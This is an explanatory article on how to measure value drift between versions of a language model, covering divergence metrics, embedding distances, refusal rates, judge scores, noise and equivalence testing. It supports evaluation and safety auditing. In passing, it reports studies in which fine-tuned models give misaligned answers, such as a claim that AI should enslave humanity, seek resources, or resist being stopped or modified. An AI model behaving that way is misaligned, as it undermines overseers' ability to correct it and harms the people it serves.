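# When drift metrics disagree about the same AI model update

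## What the metrics measure and how their verdicts can conflict

Value drift in a language model is a change between versions in what the model stably favours, permits or refuses. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which change when a developer retrains the model, fine-tunes it on new examples or compresses it to make it cheaper to run. Commercial providers also replace models without changing the product name. All of these changes count as updates. To learn whether an update changed the model's values, developers and outside auditors put the same questions to the old and new versions and compute one or more metrics on the results. Different metrics can lead to different conclusions.

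An update can change a model's values even when it isn't meant to. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites an experiment in which a model was fine-tuned to write insecure code, with no other instruction, and then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humanity. Developers of an ordinary update therefore have reason to look for drift well outside the task they meant to improve.

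### Why evaluators infer values from outputs

Nobody can look up a value in a model's parameters. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, treat a value as a latent position, one that shows only in the stances a model takes when a question calls for judgement. "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" is a question of that sort, while "What is the current immigration rate?" asks for a fact. They put 550 value-laden questions on 11 topics to each model and drew five replies to each question. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then estimated the probability that a reply supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. Averaging over questions $x$ and replies $y$ gives the value of model $\theta$ on topic $T$:

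$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\big(p(s \mid x, y, T)\big), \qquad s \in \{\text{support, neutral, oppose}\}$$

A model's stance distribution on a topic is a set of three shares that add up to one, and drift is the change in each share between two versions of the model. After fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, a small Llama model's neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, the same model's neutral share rose by only 0.01, while its supporting share rose by 0.15.

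Kaplan objects to asking a model what it values, though this would be easier, because the parameters under suspicion also produce the model's description of itself. Separate evidence suggests that such descriptions are poor guides to behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-reports with their rated behaviour. On a trait close to helpfulness, the self-reports had a correlation of only 0.18 with human ratings. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that training after the initial phase shapes how a model describes itself without making its other behaviour match.

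Which metrics an evaluator can compute depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can query a model gets its replies as text. Some providers also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens at each step. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return them for between 5 and 20 tokens per position. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) surveys commercial interfaces and reports similar limits of 20 tokens for Google's Gemini models and 5 for the Qwen models that Alibaba serves. Only someone who has the model's parameters can see the probabilities for the whole vocabulary and the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes to produce those probabilities. The provider of a hosted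 model may also withdraw the old version, which leaves an auditor with only saved replies for comparison.

### Divergences between distributions

A divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Let $P(v)$ be the probability that the old version gives to token or answer $v$, and $Q(v)$ the probability that the new version gives to it. Evaluators of language models mostly use three divergences. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged with the old version's probabilities as weights:

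$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$TV(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_v |P(v) - Q(v)|$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each version with the average of the two:

$$JS(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} KL(P \,\|\, M) + \frac{1}{2} KL(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

Suppose the old version supports a proposal in 60% of its replies, stays neutral in 30% and opposes it in 10%, while the new version does so in 40%, 30% and 30%. Total variation is 0.20, meaning that a fifth of the replies would have to change stance to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, with logarithms to base 2, is 0.05 bits. KL is not symmetric, so it is 0.19 bits with the old version as $P$ and 0.24 bits with the new version as $P$.

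KL also has no upper limit. If the new version never opposed the proposal, its share in the denominator would be zero and KL would be infinite, even if the old version had opposed it only rarely. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a practical form of this problem, in which an interface returns only the most likely tokens and a single unlikely token that drops off one list can dominate the result. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, chose total variation and Jensen-Shannon for their study of compressed models because both are symmetric and range from 0 to 1. For Jensen-Shannon, the maximum is 1 when it is measured in bits and about 0.69 with natural logarithms.

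All three formulas work on tokens or on whole answers, and the choice affects both the access they need and the result. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared token distributions by giving both versions the same text, so that they predicted each token from identical preceding words, and averaging the divergence over all positions. This requires token probabilities from both versions. Felicio used the old version's 64 most likely tokens and grouped the rest together; in the median case, the full vocabulary gave a KL only 1.003 times as large. This supports using 64 tokens, but it does not show whether the 5 or 20 that commercial interfaces return are enough.

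An evaluator needs only text to compare answer distributions. They ask each question many times, sort the replies into a few options and compare the shares. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) applies total variation and Jensen-Shannon in this way to the shares of four answer options, but it compares a model answering alone with the same model answering in a group.

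Qamar and colleagues prove that, for total variation and Jensen-Shannon, answer-level divergence can never exceed token-level divergence when a fixed rule maps tokens to answers. If probability moves from the token "Yes" to the token "yes", the token distribution changes, but the answer distribution doesn't, because both tokens count as the same answer. Summing probabilities within each answer can cancel differences between tokens but cannot create new ones. High token divergence is therefore consistent with low answer divergence, since the update may have changed the wording without changing the choices.

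### Distances between embedded replies

Free text rarely falls into a few options, and many interfaces return no probabilities at all. For such cases evaluators use an embedding model, a separate model that turns a text into a vector of numbers so that texts with similar content lie close together. Let $e_i$ and $e'_i$ be the vectors for the old and the new version's reply to prompt $i$. The mean cosine distance over $N$ prompts is

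$$D_{\cos} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e'_i}{\|e_i\|\,\|e'_i\|}\right)$$

It is zero when the vectors of each pair point the same way. *SAHOO* (2026) divides the same quantity by two so that it runs from 0 to 1. An evaluator who compares its distances with undivided ones without adjusting for this will underestimate the drift in *SAHOO* by half.

Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026), in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, instead average the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between paired replies. Over 10,000 prompts and 32 models, the closest pair of models was about 6.8 apart, while GPT-2, from 2019, averaged about 88.5 from the rest. These figures are meaningful only within the embedding model that produced them. Qiao and colleagues also note that the average distance between paired replies differs from the distance between average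 replies whenever a model's answers vary from one sample to the next. Even an unchanged version will therefore show some distance from itself. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) avoids this by using the energy distance, which subtracts the spread within each version from the distance between them. Under mild conditions, the energy distance is zero only if the two distributions of vectors match. All of these distances can be measured through an ordinary text interface.

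### Refusal rates, judges and internal readings

The refusal rate is the share of a fixed set of requests that a version declines. With $r_i = 1$ for a refusal and $r_i = 0$ otherwise,

$$R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

To measure a refusal rate, a person or a model has to decide which replies count as refusals. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early comparison of two releases of GPT-4, used hand labels for every reply to 100 sensitive questions and found that direct answers fell from 21% in March 2023 to 5% in June. Kaplan used a second language model instead, prompting it only to judge whether each reply refused or complied. A higher refusal rate is better for requests that a model should decline, but worse for harmless ones.

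A judge is a language model that labels or rates replies using a written rubric, and it can assess replies to questions where refusal is not the issue. Kaplan's questions about self-interest, for example, test whether a model turns down resources or influence that its task does not require. A classifier labels each reply as seeking, declining or hedging. Only declining counts as aligned, so the aligned rate is the share of replies labeled declining. These labels miss partial changes, such as a reply that remains acceptable but has become more self-serving, so Kaplan had another judge rate the replies from 1 (clearly misaligned) to 7 (clearly aligned). Both refusal rates and judge scores require only the text of the replies.

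Evaluators who have a model's parameters can also measure drift in its activations. They find the direction that separates replies showing a trait from replies that do not, then measure how far the new version has moved along it. Kaplan did this for seven traits, averaging over 115 test prompts, with code that Nghiem and colleagues had published.

### Distance metrics and signed metrics

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) distinguished capability metrics, such as accuracy, which measure how good a model is, from distance metrics, such as KL divergence, which measure how closely its outputs match another model's. Compression is meant to produce a smaller copy of a model, and they argued that evaluators should judge the copy by its distance from the original as well as by its accuracy. The same distinction applies to other model updates.

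When evaluating a model's values, the counterpart of a capability metric is a signed metric, meaning any number with a good and a bad direction, such as the refusal rate on harmful requests or a judge's safety score. Swapping the old and new versions turns a fall in the refusal rate into a rise, but it leaves total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence unchanged. KL divergence may change, but it is never negative. An evaluator who has only a divergence therefore cannot tell whether an update made the model better or worse. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that, for compressed models, KL tracks how much two versions disagree but is a weak guide to which is better.

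The stance drift that Bhatia and colleagues measure falls between the two kinds. It has a sign, because the neutral share can rise or fall, but whether more neutrality on immigration is good depends on what the evaluator wants from the model.

Counts of flips, items on which two versions decide differently, belong with the distance metrics. Researchers count different things under this heading:

- Felicio counts positions in a text at which the likeliest next token changes.
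- Dutta and colleagues count answers that go from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct, and leave out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those on multiple-choice tasks would raise their figures by a further 20 to 40%.
- Chen and colleagues count every prompt on which the extracted answers differ, whatever the reasoning before them.
- *RADE* (2026) counts requests for which the type of outcome changes, for instance from answering to abstaining or to referring the matter to a person.

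The formula in *RADE* serves for all of them, with $g_t(x)$ as the decision of version $t$ on request $x$:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_x\big(g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big)$$

*RADE* cautions that an update may change outcomes for the better, so a value above zero is not in itself a failure. It also cautions that when outcomes are recorded only by type, a change from one answer to another is not counted.

### Three kinds of conflict

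Two metrics can give conflicting results about whether a model changed. Qamar and colleagues compressed Teuken-7B, an open model, to 4 bits per parameter and tested it on questions about everyday physical situations. Accuracy went from 68.9% to 68.7%, which most readers would call no change. But total variation was 0.56, meaning that more than half of the probability where the answer begins had moved to other tokens, and 4.84% of the answers had flipped between right and wrong. This example concerns factual skill in a compressed model, but someone evaluating a model's values faces the same situation when the refusal rate holds steady while the replies change.

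Two metrics conflict over direction only when both are signed and one rises while the other falls. Chen and colleagues found such a conflict when they tested GPT-4 on 50 programming problems. The share of its replies that an automatic grader accepted unedited fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. With the text around the code removed, the share rose from 52% to 70% over the same period. The June version wrote correct programs more often, but it wrapped them in formatting marks that stopped them from running, despite an instruction to give only the code. Both results are correct because the first measures whether the whole reply runs and the second measures whether the code inside it does. Since the two measurements differed only in whether the surrounding text was removed, the researchers could also identify that text as the cause of the conflict.

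The remaining kind of conflict is about the size of an update, or which of two updates is larger. Sizes differ partly because the metrics use different units. In the made-up poll above, the same shift came out as 0.20, 0.19 or 0.05 depending on the formula. Conflicting rankings are more troublesome because a developer may use them to choose a release. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models reported on different base models and text collections, keeping pairs whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. KL was smaller for the model that had changed more decisions in 11% of the pairs, while total variation was smaller for that model in 1%. A developer who reads two such reports and picks the model with the lower KL will therefore sometimes pick the one that departs further from its original. These are also compressed models, and the flips are changes of token rather than of value.

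### An invented example

The following figures are invented. A developer fine-tunes a customer-service model and compares the new version with the old one on four metrics. For the two distance metrics, the developer also compares two samples of the old version's replies to see how much distance to expect when the model hasn't changed.

| Metric | Reference | Result after the update | Verdict if read alone |
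|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon divergence on 300 value questions | 0.01 bits between two samples of the old version | 0.09 bits between old and new | A clear change |
| Mean embedding distance between replies | 0.05 between two samples of the old version | 0.06 between old and new | Almost no change |
| Refusals of 200 harmful requests | 90% in the old version | 80% in the new version | Worse |
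| Judge's mean safety rating, out of 7 | 6.1 for the old version | 6.3 for the new version | Better |

The divergence is nine times its reference value, but the embedding distance is barely above its own, so the two metrics conflict over whether the model changed at all. The refusal rate and the judge conflict over the direction of the change. The new version refuses 160 of the harmful requests, down from 180, yet its mean safety rating from the judge is 0.2 points higher. The four metrics also have no common unit that the developer could use to weigh 20 fewer refusals against 0.2 points on the judge's scale.

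## Checking that a disagreement is larger than noise

Software usually picks a language model's tokens partly at random, so two runs of the same version produce different replies and slightly different scores. If an update causes a modest change, a noisy metric will often miss it even though a more precise one usually detects it. The two results then seem to conflict, although both are compatible with the same change. An evaluator should therefore rule out noise before looking for other causes.

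### Why "significant" beside "not significant" is no contradiction

Evaluators usually call a change statistically significant when its 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, excludes zero. One metric can show a significant change and another not, even when the difference between them is small enough to be noise. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, a blog post whose argument he and Hal Stern also published as a paper in 2006. Suppose one experiment gives an estimated effect of 25 and another gives 10, each with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 10. The first estimate is significant, with a p-value of 1.2%, and the second is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} = 14.1$,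 and chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

An evaluator can do the same calculation when two metrics share a unit, such as refusal rates on two sets of requests. Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, the combined width of two independent intervals is usually about 40% larger than the width of the interval for the difference between the metrics, so the overlap check misses some real differences.

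When two metrics use different units, such as percentage points of refusal and points on a judge's scale, one change can't be subtracted from the other. The evaluator has to work out the smallest change each metric could have detected and how large a change its result rules out.

### The design of Kaplan's study

Few studies of drift state how small a change they could have detected. Kaplan does in his October 2026 preprint, which tests two small open models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers directly. He fine-tuned both on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The version trained only on correct answers is the benign control. It received the same amount of training as the others, so comparing them with it separates the effect of harmful advice from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

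Each version then answered three sets of questions:

- Self-interest: the questions about resources and influence described earlier, 30 in all, each in six paraphrases.
- Oversight: 30 questions on whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, also in six paraphrases.
- Harmful requests: 35 requests from HarmBench, a public collection, without paraphrases.

A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, labeled the replies. The aligned rate is the share of replies labeled as accepting oversight or, for harmful requests, the refusal rate. Kaplan induced the drift deliberately in models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, so his precision figures may not apply to large commercial models.

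### Identical conditions and paired comparisons

The evaluator sends the same prompts to both versions with the same system prompt, length limit, reasoning setting and temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each token. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise but doesn't remove it. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts 20 or 30 times at temperature zero and counted the distinct replies. The count averaged 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. Any difference in wording counted as a new reply, so these figures don't show how often the meaning changed.

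Hardware can also affect the readings. Kaplan's readings for the unmodified Qwen varied by up to about 3 points between instances of a rented server, which is about the smallest drift he could detect. Running both versions side by side on one server avoids this, but users of a commercial interface can't do that.

Because both versions answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract their scores question by question. Some questions draw more misaligned replies than others from any version, and the subtraction removes much of that variation. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, uses the standard error for paired data:

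$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{SD_1^2 + SD_2^2 - 2\,r\,SD_1\,SD_2}{N}}$$

Here $SD_1$ and $SD_2$ are the standard deviations of the two versions' scores across $N$ questions, and $r$ is the correlation between those scores. If the standard deviations are equal and $r$ is 0.5, an unpaired comparison would need twice as many questions as a paired one for the same precision.

### The null test

A null test applies the metric to two independent samples of one unchanged version. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Kaplan ran this test on 40 combinations of model and settings. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about 3 points, but the differences went in both directions and averaged only 0.6. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases on self-interest, 1 on oversight and none on harmful requests. Chance alone should produce about 2 in 40, so an evaluator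 who computes many metrics should expect some false alarms.

With a distance metric, even an unchanged version normally shows some distance from itself in the null test, so the evaluator has to compare the update's distance with that baseline instead of with zero. Chen and colleagues did this with 1,506 questions from opinion surveys. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of the answers changed. When they ran each version twice, 2.8% of the answers differed for March and 7.0% for June. Randomness therefore accounts for only a small part of the 27%. A mismatch of 8% between the versions would have been weak evidence of drift.

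In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used simulation rather than measurement to estimate how much benchmark scores would change from noise alone. They tested three successive generations from each of four lines of open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Each benchmark had 200 items, which every model answered under three prompt templates. The average absolute change in a benchmark score from one generation to the next was 8.00 points. To simulate no change, they gave every generation of a line the same success rate on a given benchmark and template, then drew random scores from it. These scores differed by 2.22 points on average, so benchmark scores would appear to move by about 2 points even if no model had changed.

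Fan and colleagues use the ratio of 3.6 between the two figures to describe size, not to test significance. They kept only totals, so they couldn't pair the results item by item. They also simulated the three templates as independent, although all three use the same 200 items. If the three templates together carried no more information than one, the noise would be $\sqrt{3}$ times as large, or about 3.8 points, which is still less than half the observed change. Four of the five benchmarks are adapted from published ones. The generations also differ in training recipe and sometimes in size, so the 8.00-point change doesn't indicate what a routine update would do.

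Some conflicts in this audit are much larger than the reference value. From the first to the second generation of Gemma, the truthfulness score fell by 9.6 points while the score on a benchmark about when to refuse rose by 13.6. Noise is unlikely to explain a conflict that large.

### Resampling by question

Six paraphrases of one question tend to draw similar answers, so they aren't six independent pieces of evidence. Kaplan therefore resamples whole questions. The method draws 30 questions at random, with replacement, from a set of 30, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every reply to each question drawn and computes the difference between the versions. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

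In Kaplan's data, the correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. At that maximum, the correct interval was about 1.7 times as wide as one that counted every reply as independent. An evaluator who counts every reply as independent for one metric but not for another can mistake noise for a disagreement between them. The test used in the insecure-code experiment had only eight questions, and Kaplan points out that even thousands of replies would give only eight independent units.

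### Minimum detectable drift

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that a test would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates also scatter around the true value, and 80% of them fall no more than 0.84 standard errors short of it. The true change therefore has to be

$$\text{minimum detectable drift} = (1.96 + 0.84) \times SE = 2.8 \times SE$$

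The evaluator multiplies the result by 1.16 for a probability of 90%, or by 1.29 for 95%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

These are some of Kaplan's values, in percentage points, for comparisons in which he found little or no drift:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Oversight | Harmful requests |
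|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning: harmful against correct examples in the prompt | 2.5 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen with reasoning: 75% harmful advice against the benign control | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen without reasoning: benign control against the original | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama: benign control against the original | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

Precision depends partly on how often a model gives the aligned answer. With reasoning, Qwen did so on about 95% of the self-interest prompts, which leaves little room for random variation. Llama did so on about 63%, and its answers varied more. Results on the harmful requests are the least precise because that set has only 35 prompts, compared with 180 in each of the other sets.

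Suppose an update lowers both the self-interest score and the refusal rate by 8 points. At the precision in the table's second row, the self-interest test would almost certainly detect the change. The refusal test has a standard error of about 5 points and would detect it only about one time in three. Most evaluations of that update would show a clear change in self-interest but not in refusals, even though the true change is the same size.

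In one example from Kaplan's results, a judge's ratings of Llama on self-interest fell by 0.42 on the seven-point scale after training on correct medical advice, and he counts this as a detected shift. The aligned rate, based on labels for replies to the same questions, also fell, by 2.2 points. That drop was not significant, but this measure could reliably detect only drifts of about 10.8 points or more.

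A more consistent labeling model would have reduced the noise only slightly. When the model scored 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label to 98.5% of them. Its inconsistency caused 2% to 16% of the noise in the self-interest comparisons, and the randomness of the tested models caused most of the rest. A labeling model that repeats the same error every time adds nothing to this figure, so a low value doesn't show that its labels are correct. Adding questions would have helped more. Kaplan estimates that he would have needed 50 to 140 questions on self-interest, instead of 30, to detect a drift of 5 points in Llama or in Qwen without reasoning.

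Rare behavior requires far larger samples. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a misalignment rate has risen from 0.4% to 0.9%. For independent replies, the number needed from each version is

$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2\,\big(p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.0129}{0.005^2} \approx 4{,}000$$

Several replies to the same question aren't independent, so a comparison needs more replies than it would if they were. Kaplan notes that published rates of misalignment after narrow fine-tuning are often below 1% in open models. A small study that finds no difference between two such rates is therefore weak evidence against another metric that does find one.

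### Equivalence bounds for null results

A non-significant result doesn't show that nothing changed, since the test may have been too weak to detect a change. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the claim rested on a non-significant result. An equivalence test can support a claim of no meaningful change. The evaluator chooses the smallest change that would matter, say 5 points, and tests whether the data rule out a change that large in either direction. They do at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −5 and +5 points. The interval is 90% because each direction has its own 5% test.

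Kaplan reports an equivalence bound for each null result on self-interest, which is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Qwen trained on 75% harmful advice and tested with reasoning scored 1.2 points below the benign control, with an interval from −2.9 to +0.9. The bound is therefore 2.9 points, which rules out a drift of 5 points on these questions in that setting, though without reasoning the same model scored 30 points below the control. Llama's benign control scored 2.2 points below the original model. This difference was also not significant, but the interval ran from −8.6 to +4.2, so the bound is 8.6 points and a drift of 5 points or more is still possible. Both results would appear as "no change" in a report that gave only significance.

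The significance test and the equivalence test together have four possible outcomes. If an evaluator detects a change, either it could be large enough to matter or it is too small to matter. If they detect no change, they may be able to rule out any change that matters, or the result may be undetermined. Two metrics conflict over whether a model changed in a way that matters only when one detects such a change and the other rules it out. If the second metric's result is undetermined, the evaluator needs more data to tell whether the two conflict.

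Lakens recommends setting the threshold before seeing the data, because an evaluator could otherwise choose one that produces the desired conclusion. When there is no theoretical or practical basis for a threshold, he suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough data to detect as the threshold. Kaplan calculated his bounds after the experiments, but he publishes them, so readers can apply their own thresholds.

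### Reliable change on single questions

Flip counts raise the same problem for single questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, adapted the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where researchers use it to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. He put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to old and new versions of two small models, ten times each, and recorded the share of correct answers to each question. The index divides the change in that share, from $p_1$ to $p_2$, by an estimate of its noise:

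$$RCI = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{SEM_1^2 + SEM_2^2}}, \qquad SEM = SD(p)\,\sqrt{1 - r_{xx}}$$

$SD(p)$ is the standard deviation of the shares across questions. The reliability $r_{xx}$ measures how closely results from a random half of the ten replies match those from the other half, corrected for the halved sample size. An index above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change, which in this study meant a change of at least two answers in ten.

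Cacioli then compared the index with the common practice of taking one reply from each version with randomness switched off. For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the single reply flipped between right and wrong on 329 questions, and 83 of these (25%) showed no reliable change. Of the 425 questions with a reliable change, 179 (42%) did not flip. These percentages are rough, partly because the paper gives inconsistent totals for this pair. It reports 426 reliably changed questions in one place, but 321 improved and 270 deteriorated in another.

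A more serious weakness is that the index uses one noise estimate for all questions. The estimate is small because most of the 2,000 questions were so easy or so hard that the models almost always gave the same result. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, then about half the time ten replies from each will differ by two or more correct answers, and the index will report a reliable change where there is none. Cacioli acknowledges that noise varies between questions and suggests a model that allows for it. He also shuffled the version labels to see how many changes chance could produce. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the index classed 254 questions as reliably worse, fewer than the 299 at the upper end of the shuffled results.

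These questions test knowledge, but the same calculation works for the rate at which a model refuses a request. If that rate is near 50%, the evaluator should compare the change in it with the binomial noise for that request and collect more than ten replies.

### A conflict that disappears

Noise can also make metrics appear to disagree about the direction of a change. For Qwen without reasoning, Kaplan found that the aligned rate on self-interest was 5.0 points higher in the benign control than in the original model, with an interval from 0.6 to 9.4. But the judge rated the control 0.14 points lower. Some of the labeled replies were based on a misunderstanding of the question and took no position. When he excluded them, the gain fell to 2.5 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +7.0, which includes zero.

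The invented customer-service model from the previous section shows the calculation. After the update, its refusal rate on 200 harmful requests fell from 90% to 80%, while the judge's mean safety rating rose from 6.1 to 6.3. Suppose that 29 requests went from refused to answered and 9 went the other way. The paired standard error is

$$SE = \frac{\sqrt{29 + 9 - (29 - 9)^2/200}}{200} = 0.03$$

or 3 percentage points. Suppose also that the judge rated replies to 40 advice questions, each in five wordings, instead of the replies to the harmful requests. The developer first counts those 200 replies as independent and then resamples by question.

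| Test | Change | Standard error | 95% interval | Minimum detectable drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | −10 points | 3.0 | −15.9 to −4.1 | 8.4 |
| Judge, replies counted as independent | +0.20 | 0.09 | +0.02 to +0.38 | 0.25 |
| Judge, resampled by question | +0.20 | 0.15 | −0.09 to +0.49 | 0.42 |

In the first calculation, the judge's scores appear to improve significantly while refusals fall significantly. This conflict disappears with the correct interval for the judge. On a plot with a line at zero, the refusal interval lies entirely on the worse side, while the judge's interval crosses the line. The new version refuses fewer harmful requests, but the judge test hasn't established a change in either direction on the advice questions.

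The judge test doesn't show that the advice stayed the same, either. Its 90% interval runs from −0.05 to +0.45, so the equivalence bound is 0.45 points, too wide for a developer who cares about changes of 0.3. Detecting a true rise of 0.2 would take about 180 questions instead of 40. If a test of that size confirmed the rise, the two metrics would have moved in opposite directions by more than noise can explain, and the developer would have to look for the cause in what each metric measures.

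## When output divergence and behaviour rates disagree

Output divergence and a behaviour rate, such as the refusal rate, can both be correct and still disagree. The divergence may be large while the rate stays the same, or small even though the model has reversed an important decision. Most of the research on this concerns compressed models and measures token choices and test accuracy, not values, so applying it to refusals or stances is an inference. The arithmetic holds for any pass-or-fail outcome, but the relationships measured in that research may not.

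### How a large divergence can leave a rate unchanged

A rate is an average over many items, so changes in opposite directions cancel. Nikolić and colleagues express this as a formula. They gave $N$ prompts to an original model and a compressed copy and marked each reply as a pass or a fail. The volume is the number of flips, meaning prompts on which only one of the two passes. The direction $f$ is the share of those flips on which the copy passes and the original fails. Each improvement adds one pass and each deterioration removes one, so

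$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \frac{\text{volume} \times (2f - 1)}{N}$$

The formula is exact when the score is the share of prompts passed, and approximate when the score is an average over categories of different sizes.

Suppose two updates are each tested on 1,000 prompts. The first flips 120 replies, 60 for the better and 60 for the worse, so $f$ is 0.5 and the score doesn't change. The second flips only 30 replies, all for the worse, so $f$ is 0 and the score falls by 3 points. The first update has four times as many flips, but only the second lowers the score.

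Refusals of harmful requests fit the formula if a refusal counts as a pass. In the invented customer-service model, 29 requests went from refused to answered and 9 went the other way. The volume is 38 and $f$ is 9/38, or 0.24, so the formula gives a change of −0.10. The refusal rate fell by 10 points, from 90% to 80%, but 19% of the decisions changed. Stance questions fit the formula only after the evaluator decides which stance counts as a pass.

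The number of flips also affects how precisely an evaluator can estimate the change in the rate. By the paired formula used for that model's refusals, 120 evenly split flips on 1,000 prompts give a standard error of 1.1 points, so the 95% interval for the "unchanged" score runs from −2.1 to +2.1 points. With 30 flips in one direction, the standard error is 0.5 points. An unchanged rate is therefore weaker evidence of stability when many decisions have flipped.

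Fewer flips can cancel out when the rate is near 0% or 100%. Suppose both versions refuse 180 of 200 harmful requests. For every request that the new version has started to answer, it must have started to refuse one of the 20 that the old version answered. At most 40 requests can therefore flip without changing the 90% rate, while all 200 could flip if the rate were 50%. Even flips that cancel out may matter, for example if the new version refuses more requests for insults and answers more requests about weapons. An evaluator who finds many flips behind a steady rate has to read the flipped items to see whether they matter.

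### Why opposite flips often balance

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues applied six compression schemes to several models and tested the compressed models on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped between right and wrong. As they removed more of one model's final layers, or set more of its parameters to zero, its accuracy on a test of general knowledge barely changed while the flips increased steadily.

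This near-balance is surprising because, on a question with four options, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can become right in only one way. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the margin, the difference in probability between a model's first and second choices. For Llama 2 70B on the general-knowledge test, the average margin was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Compression changes the probabilities slightly, and a slight change is more likely to alter the answer when the margin is small. One 4-bit copy of the model changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

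On a hypothetical 1,000-question test where the original model gets 600 answers right, those percentages would mean that 30 right answers become wrong and 53 of the 400 wrong answers change. If a third of those 53 changed to the correct option, about 18 would become right. Accuracy would then fall by only 1.2 points, even though 48 answers had switched between right and wrong.

When a model can only refuse or comply, every changed decision is a switch from one to the other. Whether these switches cancel out in the overall refusal rate depends on how many requests lie close to the boundary on each side and which way the update pushes them. Compression has no intended direction, but fine-tuning pushes a model toward its training examples, so there is less reason to expect fine-tuning's effects on refusals to balance.

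Dutta and colleagues also looked for effects in free text. GPT-4 rated replies in two-turn conversations, and most compression schemes lowered the score of Llama 2 70B by about 5%. The researchers also read a sample of replies themselves and judged the 4-bit copy clearly worse at following instructions, although its accuracy on the general-knowledge test was within 1% of the original's. That judgement was subjective. Some smaller models also scored higher after compression, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in GPT-4's ratings. They regard flips as a warning that behaviour differs, which may or may not cause trouble in a given use.

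### What KL predicts among compressed models

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether KL divergence can predict volume, direction or score. They collected 28 compressed copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a model for programming. The tests covered coding, following instructions, using software tools, mathematics and general knowledge. These are the rank correlations between a copy's KL from the original and its combined results, first for all copies and then for those with the lowest KL:

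| Correlation of KL with | Qwen, all 28 copies | Qwen, 17 closest | Devstral, all 41 copies | Devstral, 16 closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| Volume of flips | +0.97 | +0.94 | +0.92 | +0.55 |
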